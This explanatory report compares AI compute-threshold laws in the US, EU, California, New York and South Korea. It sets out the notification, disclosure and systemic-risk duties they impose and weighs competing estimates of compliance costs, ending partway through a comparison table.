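# Are the duties attached to AI compute thresholds heavy enough to change research direction?

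## What are compute thresholds, and what must a developer do after crossing one?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law places duties on an AI model's developer. California, New York and the European Union have each written one into law, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 until January 2025. All four concern general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The duties range from sending a regulator a notice to running a permanent programme of testing and risk control. Some critics fear that these duties could push developers toward methods that need less computation, but whether they could depends first on what the duties require.

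*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives practical reasons for a law to measure computation. A developer can estimate the amount before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. An outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's design. And because computation costs money, a high threshold leaves small developers alone. Heim and Koessler call computation an imperfect proxy for danger, since some models above a given threshold will be harmless and some below it will be dangerous.

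### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the American thresholds are 10^26, ten times as high.

This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^25 in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so they take longer.

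Counting chips and hours is one way to arrive at the figure. The other starts from the model itself and needs only two numbers. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. The second is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, so four more. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

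training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters it released openly in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half the American one, so the model falls under the EU regime but not the others.

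The rule must be applied carefully to some designs. In a "mixture of experts", for instance, only part of the model processes each token, so the formula should include only the parameters in use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, therefore recommends that developers report both the hardware-based and the parameter-based estimates, so that a regulator can investigate any large gap between them. It also notes that no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different designs. The laws add a further difficulty because they count some of the computation done after the main training run.

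A fixed threshold that covers only a handful of models when legislators choose it soon covers many more, because training compute grows quickly. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the leading models take only about a year and a half to go from 10^25 to 10^26.

### Notification and reporting

The lightest duties are notification-level duties, which require a developer to tell somebody about a model but not to change it or wait for permission to release it. Almost all the duties attached to the first American threshold were of this kind.

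President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As Heim and Koessler describe it, a company had to notify the government of any ongoing or planned work on such a model. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) from physical and digital theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Finally, it had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and any steps it had taken in response. The order set no pass mark for those tests. A separate threshold covered computing clusters above a certain speed, whether or not anyone used them for training.

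In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule and published an estimate of the reporting burden, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, listed the order as rescinded in June 2025.

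Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider, the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that the model will reach it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the notice must include an estimate of the compute and an explanation of how the provider made that estimate, including any approximations.

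Erben and colleagues reason that a developer will typically "know" a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final training run starts, because nobody commits that much money to a run without planning it. They would go further than the Act and have providers send a first notice when they decide how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training, then a fuller one at the end of training and another once the model is final. The first notice could include the number of chips, the expected duration and the basic design, but nothing about how the model behaves, because there would be no model yet.

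The European notice alone requires no more of a company than the American one did, and arguably less. But under Article 51 the Commission also presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, and this presumption triggers much heavier duties. The provider may contest it with evidence such as test scores, but the duties stay in force while the Commission considers the case. A provider that loses may have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

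### Public disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

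Developers in the lower tier must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), the report must include the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. These developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report safety risks.

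A large developer must also write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies and responds to catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased weights and governs internal use of its models. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company must review the framework every year. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

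New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 10^26 line, the same $500 million tier and nearly the same framework and transparency report. It differs mainly in these respects:

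- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against California's 15 days.
- A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Without a current statement it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and each day without one can cost it $1,000.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
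- Accredited universities in New York are exempt for academic research.

The Act does not let the regulator decide whether a model is safe enough to release, although the filing requirement resembles a licence. But the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting and publication requirements by rule, so the New York duties could grow without a new statute.

Developers can disclose the required information in a model card or system card, which labs commonly publish with a release. The legislature also found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, so for them much of the work predates the law. However, a large developer must "comply with" its framework as well as publish it, and failing to do so is itself a violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, so an ambitious framework gives a company more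 commitments it can be penalized for breaking than a vague one does. Smaller frontier developers escape most of this because the Act's main penalty clause applies only to large developers.

Both states started with heavier duties. California's SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown in place before training began, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Its penalties ran up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% after that. New York's original RAISE Act also required an annual audit. It banned developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after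 that. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, reports that the March amendment removed the audit and the ban and cut the penalties.

The amendment also removed the RAISE Act's coverage of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The original Act covered the smaller model whenever the larger one was a frontier model. Under the amended Act, a company can leave the Act's scope by distilling a frontier model, as long as the smaller model's own compute stays below the threshold.

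South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also attaches safety duties to systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The Act leaves that amount to a presidential decree, and the government's 2025 draft of the decree put it at 10^26 FLOP. The duties go beyond disclosure, since the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life and be able to respond to safety incidents.

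### The EU's systemic-risk duties

The AI Act applies some duties to all general-purpose models, so a developer cannot avoid them by staying under 10^25 FLOP. For example, providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content, according to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines (copy hosted by PPC Land, 2025).

Once a model crosses the threshold, Article 55 adds the systemic-risk duties, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarised. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberately attacking it to find weak points), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse.

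These duties require a provider in the EU to mitigate risk, even beyond what it has committed to in its own documents. That may mean retraining a model, restricting who can use it or holding back a release, though the Act does not require approval before release. Neither California nor New York imposes a duty to mitigate. A large developer there must describe its mitigations and then follow its own description.

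Providers partly decide how much work this involves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, observes that companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Two firms could both claim to have complied after very different amounts of effort.

Most of the available detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that a provider can follow to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's Commitment 8, under which a provider must define who is responsible for overseeing systemic risk, who owns the risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is sound. The provider must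 also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". These requirements govern how the company is organised, and they last as long as it has a model with systemic risk.

A provider that signs and follows the Code still carries some legal risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies draw up, create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

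The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

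The 10^25 threshold has not changed, despite plenty of pressure to change it. Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, using a delegated act, a form of secondary law that it can adopt itself. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that the existing one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted it to target the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also acknowledged that as methods improve, models need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a regulator that wants to keep covering models at that level has to lower the threshold.

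The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. No amendment is known as of December 2026.

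| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government of training; report on security of weights and on red-team results | Covered planned and ongoing work | None in the order itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, with a compute estimate and method | Within two weeks of reaching the line or knowing the model will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
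| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report and incident reports; large developers also publish a risk framework | Report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same core duties; large developers also file an ownership statement and pay a fee | Report by release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing |
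| EU AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure model and infrastructure | Continuous | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can designate a model as subject to the systemic-risk duties because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute never reached 10^25 (last row). This limits what a European developer can gain by staying below that threshold. Neither American state gives its regulator the power to designate models this way.

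### The dispute

Erben and colleagues, who favour thresholds, warn that every legal definition of training compute creates an incentive to design models that satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the methods that Pistillo and Villalobos have catalogued: a developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model it already has, or use more computation when the model answers questions, which none of the threshold laws in that paper's survey counts. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another. Sara Hooker calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) because the link between compute and risk keeps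 changing. That could be true even if no developer changed its plans. Heim and Koessler, the main voices on the other side, argue that a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, and they regard efficiency gains as ordinary progress that would happen with or without a threshold. In their view, a threshold should only identify models for closer evaluation, and the results should determine which safeguards each model needs. The disclosure laws of California and New York fit that description. Article 55 fits it less well, since a provider that crosses 10^25 takes on the duty to mitigate at the same time as the duty to evaluate.

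## How much do notification and reporting duties cost?

The best evidence on the cost of notification comes from the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, because the department had to estimate the work involved and industry groups disputed its estimate. The rule never took effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that days after President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule, a new order directed agencies to revise or rescind the policies that stemmed from the old one. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists the proposal and no final rule. Every figure for the rule is therefore a forecast, though companies had some experience to draw on from a mandatory one-off survey that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent to AI developers in January 2024.

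### The proposed procedure

Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to report if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. It would first email BIS on a fixed date each quarter. BIS would send back questions on the subjects named in the order, including who owned the model's weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could ask for more time. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this by email for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop.

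Acquiring a large computing cluster triggered the same duties. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Some of the largest developers would therefore have had to report even if they kept every model below 10^26 operations.

In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) describes the basic duty as little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months, but adds that BIS could ask about anything it considered relevant and companies would have to answer. The workload would therefore have depended on questions that BIS had not yet written. Failing to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*.

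### The official estimate and its critics

BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, and it thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about two months of one person's time. BIS did not convert the hours into money, but at an assumed $150 an hour, they would cost each company about $50,000 a year.

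Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 training run at about $70 million in mid-2024. The paperwork would add 0.07% to that, less than the cost of two hours of computing in a hundred-day run. Leaving the hardware idle for one day would cost the developer about $700,000, or 14 times as much as the paperwork. The lack of a waiting period in the rule therefore matters much more than whether BIS correctly estimated the hours of paperwork.

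BIS may well have got its estimate wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) read 333 hours as the most that BIS expected of any company, but if the total is fixed at 5,000 hours, five companies would have had 1,000 hours each. The Chamber's members thought the estimate was too low because each report would need work from lawyers and from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, agreed. None of the three offered its own number. They mostly wanted to report once or twice a year instead of four times, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions.

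Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, sought an independent figure by asking three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. Rinehart concludes that official estimates tend to be too low. For the BIS rule, however, one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure, one was slightly above it, and one was more than three times as high. These are guesses, and Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic". Rinehart also reports a much higher figure from the chief executive of Pundi X, but that company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, which is very different from training frontier models.

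| Estimate for the BIS rule | Hours per company per year | Cost at $150 an hour | Share of a $70 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, if 15 companies report | 333 | $50,000 | 0.07% |
| BIS, if 5 companies report | 1,000 | $150,000 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT (Rinehart) | 280 | $42,000 | 0.06% |
| Grok (Rinehart) | 380 | $57,000 | 0.08% |
| Claude (Rinehart) | 1,140 | $171,000 | 0.2% |
| Pundi X's chief executive (Rinehart) | Not given | $570,000 to $815,500 (as stated) | 0.8% to 1.2% |

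The hourly rate is uncertain too. Rinehart found that outside cybersecurity consultants charge about $148 an hour, but senior AI researchers cost far more. Even at $500 an hour, the official figure of 333 hours a year comes to $167,000, or 0.2% of the cost of the run. At $150 an hour, the work would have to take about 4,700 hours a year, 14 times the official figure, to cost 1% of the run.

Official estimates of paperwork can be that far off. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But leading labs did not respond as if this estimate were that far off. Bullock read their comments and found no objection to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions,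 clearer definitions and secure handling. OpenAI wanted BIS to stick to standardized questions relevant to national security. Labs may have been reluctant to oppose a safety measure in public, and they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Still, a company that expected the rule to disrupt its training plans would have had good reason to say so.

### Disclosure under SB 53

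There is no known official count of the hours that California's SB 53 requires, so an estimate has to start from the duties. These are light for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the transparency report required of these developers "high-level", and a company would tell its customers most of what is in it anyway. If the report took 100 hours, it would cost $15,000 at the same assumed rate of $150 an hour.

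Large developers have much more to write, but they had written much of it before SB 53 existed. Twenty leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, more than a year before the law passed, and those commitments included publishing a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, finds that the state bills that became law are the ones that "mirror industrial practice". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* notes that California also accepts a system card in place of a separate transparency report. The same safety framework can also meet much of what New York and the EU's Code of Practice require.

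Some of the work is new. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Within 30 days of making a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change. It must also give employees a way to report dangers anonymously and send monthly updates to those who do.

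Suppose all this took five full-time employees, which is probably more than needed. At 2,000 hours each, they would cost $1.5 million a year. That is 30 times the BIS figure, but about 2% of a $70 million training run and 0.3% of the minimum revenue for this tier. A developer that trains several large models a year can spread the cost across them.

As of December 2026, the end of the law's first year, no developer is known to have published its actual costs. The positions that companies and trade groups took on the bill are weaker evidence. Anthropic supported it, while CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic presumably expected to meet the duties easily, but a company that already publishes a lot may also like a law that costs its rivals more.

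California's privacy rules are a rough comparison because they also require companies to assess risks and report on them. The state's economists estimated that the first risk assessment would take 120 hours, or about $6,800 at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, and that later years would take 15% to 30% of that. When Rinehart asked chatbots to estimate the same task, he got 400 to 580 hours from Claude and Grok, and 90 to 250 from ChatGPT, a range that includes the official figure. Even 580 hours at $150 an hour would cost only $87,000. The cost may fall with time. *Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI will make some compliance tasks cheaper, though it accepts that regulation can stay costly after much of the work is automated.

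### Costs that hours leave out

An hourly estimate leaves out the risk of giving secrets to a government. The quarterly email would have told BIS when a company planned its next very large training run, and the answers would have described how it protected its weights. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want both. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, forbids disclosure of such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defense, but that doesn't prevent theft. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held data and warned that emailing an encrypted file and then its password is little protection once someone has broken into the inbox.

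The risk of a leak could easily cost a company more than the paperwork. If the company valued the information at $1 billion and put the yearly chance of a leak through the regulator at one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, 20 times the cost of the paperwork. Both numbers are invented, but neither is absurd. A regulator can reduce the risk cheaply with a secure portal and narrower questions, which is roughly what the trade associations requested. SB 53 exposes less information. It lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. It also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law.

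These documents can also be used against the developer in court. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for a violation is substantial but only 1.4% of the cost of a $70 million training run. Other lawsuits are probably a larger risk. If a model contributed to serious harm, the victims' lawyers could quote the developer's own risk assessment as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The developer's lawyers will therefore want to review every sentence, which takes time and may make the reports less candid. But companies that published frameworks and system cards before 2026 had already accepted most of this risk, so the law adds only part of it.

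Developers' greatest fear may be that reporting will lead to heavier duties. BIS wrote that the information would help the government decide whether it needed to act to make AI products for the defense industry safe. Four months after proposing the reporting rule, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it also imposed the first restrictions on exporting model weights, for models above a certain compute threshold. So a threshold that had triggered only reports could come to trigger a restriction on business. But Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before some of its requirements were due to start.

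California and New York both dropped planned requirements for independent audits, but Illinois has since approved a bill that requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS.

Fear of heavier duties is a good reason to oppose a reporting rule but a weaker reason to keep a model below the threshold, because the government can choose a different trigger for the heavier duties. The federal government did so in June 2026, when it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two named Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The voluntary framework that followed from that month's executive order covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", in the words of the Center for American Progress. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes this order as reaching further than Biden's. Using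 less than 10^26 FLOP to reach the same capabilities would not have protected a developer from either measure.

### Open-source projects

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that the rule would burden open-source AI most. Many people contribute to open-source projects informally and across borders, and it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the model. Requiring contributors to track ownership and security could therefore discourage them from taking part.

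The rule's definitions give this some support. A "company" included "any other organized group of persons", whether or not it sought a profit, and BIS named academic institutions and research centers as examples. The rule did not exempt open-source work, and its questions suited such work poorly. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone may possess them, and security measures against copying no longer serve a purpose. BIS did not explain how such a developer should answer.

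The duty to report applied to whoever conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a very large cluster. It did not apply to someone who only fixed a bug, contributed data or fine-tuned a downloaded model on a few chips. Even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, would not have triggered the rule by itself. Training an open model above the threshold would have cost tens of millions of dollars, and the developer would almost always have been a company that had lawyers and had clearly run the training.

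The objection would be valid for a volunteer project that pooled computers in many places to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. BIS could have addressed it by letting one organizer file for the group and by dropping the questions about protecting weights that the project planned to release.

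## How much do the EU's systemic-risk duties cost?

The EU's duties cost more than the American ones because, besides reporting on its model, a provider has to test it, secure it and mitigate its risks. One estimate is about €1 million per model, less than 0.5% of the investment, while critics of the AI Act often cite 17% of development costs or €400,000 per product. The €1 million estimate omits several large costs, and the critics' figures are not for general-purpose models.

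### A line-by-line estimate

The €1 million figure comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, wrote during the final negotiations over the Act. The figure covers three items.

The largest cost is internal evaluation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the memo assumes five extra people for three months, on top of the company's existing testers. Three work in operations or law at €200,000 a year. The other two are research scientists at €424,906 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found advertised for such work. The five cost about €362,500 for the three months. The memo adds a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute, which makes four months at 10^25 FLOP and a little over five at 10^26.

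External evaluation means paying outside experts to check whether the model complies. A one-month evaluation costs about €92,000, which covers ten expert-days at $3,000 each, €30,000 in flat fees and the time of one and a half of the provider's staff. A model that fails needs a second evaluation. The Future Society puts the chance of failure at 50% for a 10^25 model, so the expected cost is 1.5 × €92,000 ≈ €138,000. At 10^26, it assumes a 90% chance of failure and a three-month evaluation.

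Documentation and quality management cost a flat €360,000. About €330,000 of this pays for a quality management system, the written procedures and internal checks a company uses to make sure it follows the rules.

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
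| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Assumed investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Total as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter duties, starting at 10^24 FLOP. Because it wants more regulation, it has a reason to find the costs low. But it based its staffing costs on San Francisco salaries, which it says are two to three times as high as European ones, and this raises its estimate.

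A bigger problem is that the estimate priced a draft of the Act. Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposal of June 2023, required a quality management system and registration in an EU database. Article 55 of the final Act requires neither, but it does require incident reporting, which the draft did not. The estimate also leaves out cybersecurity, which both texts cover, and the cost of making a model safer or delaying its release. The memo assumes that half of all 10^25 FLOP models fail their first evaluation, and it adds €46,000 for repeating the evaluation but nothing for the fixes the provider has to make first.

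### A share of what?

The percentages look tiny partly because the denominator is so large. The €234 million at 10^25 FLOP consists of €135 million for AI chips, €58 million for other hardware, €41 million for a year's staff and just under €1 million for energy. This total includes the full price of a cluster bought for one model, without subtracting what the cluster is worth afterwards. In reality, the developer would train its next model on the same chips, or rent chips instead of buying them.

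Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost only $7 million. They assumed that a developer could rent Nvidia's H100 chips for $1.80 an hour, which they considered optimistic, and they left out staff costs and all computing other than the final run. The Future Society's figure of €1 million is about a seventh of that.

Neither denominator is close to what a typical developer spends on a model. Adding The Future Society's €41 million for staff to the rented compute gives about €48 million, and €1 million is 2% of that. A small company would employ fewer people, so its percentage would be higher.

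Compliance's share of the training cost would also rise over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend has held since mid-2024, the $7 million run costs about $3 million at the end of 2026, and the same €1 million of compliance equals about a third of that. Evaluators' salaries don't tend to fall this way, although AI may eventually do some of their work.

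### The 17% and the €400,000

Both of the critics' figures go back to a study that the European Commission published on 21 April 2021, the day it proposed the AI Act. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote it, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The study estimated the cost of complying with the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses, such as software that assesses students or decides school admissions.

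The Center for Data Innovation then wrote that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only to companies that met none of the requirements beforehand.

The €400,000 figure has a similar history. The Center presented it as the most a small business would pay for one high-risk product that required a quality management system. CEPS had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain, and it suspects that the Center added the highest setup estimate to one year's maintenance. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, defended including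 the cost of the system. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". Mueller has a point about companies that don't have one, and CEPS agrees that the cost matters for small firms.

Later papers overstate what the numbers show. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives €400,000 as the possible cost for some "AI systems and models". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats the claim that the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense.

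Neither number applies to the systemic-risk duties, because legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after the 2021 proposal. A percentage taken from single-purpose products would also be unsuitable for a large training run, because a risk assessment does not take a hundred times as long when the model costs a hundred times as much. Seventeen percent of The Future Society's €234 million would be €40 million, forty times its own total. Seventeen percent of a $7 million run is $1.2 million, which is coincidentally close to that total.

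Estimates for small firms have the same weakness. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives a compliance cost of €301,200 when calculated as a fixed sum and about €4 million when calculated as a proportion of the AI market's value. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, but for a company of 50 people with a high-risk product.

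One part of the 2021 study is still relevant, because The Future Society took its €330,000 estimate for quality management from the Commission's impact assessment, which that study supported. A third of The Future Society's total for a 10^25 model is therefore an old estimate for a different kind of product.

### What the Code adds to existing practice

The Code of Practice is a better guide to the work the duties require. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the final text of the Code's safety chapter, which contains ten commitments, many with deadlines. But a task adds to the compliance burden only if the company would not have done it anyway.

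Leading companies had already done a good deal of what the Code requires. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and nine said when they would halt a release. Such a policy covers most of the "framework" that the Code requires. The Code also requires a report on each model, and a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls these reports "basically system cards".

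CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, by contrast, writes that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". It notes that almost no company defines how much risk it will accept, and cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. This is compatible with METR's account, because METR recorded what the policies contained, while CSET also considered how well companies tested their models.

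The gap has since narrowed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. The timing suggests the laws prompted some of this work. If so, that work counts as part of the duties' burden, even though the companies now present it as their own policy.

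External testing is another partial overlap between existing practice and the Code. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, both examined early versions of an Anthropic model before its release. The Code makes this kind of testing a general requirement.

| Area | Already common among leading companies | New under the Code |
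|---|---|---|
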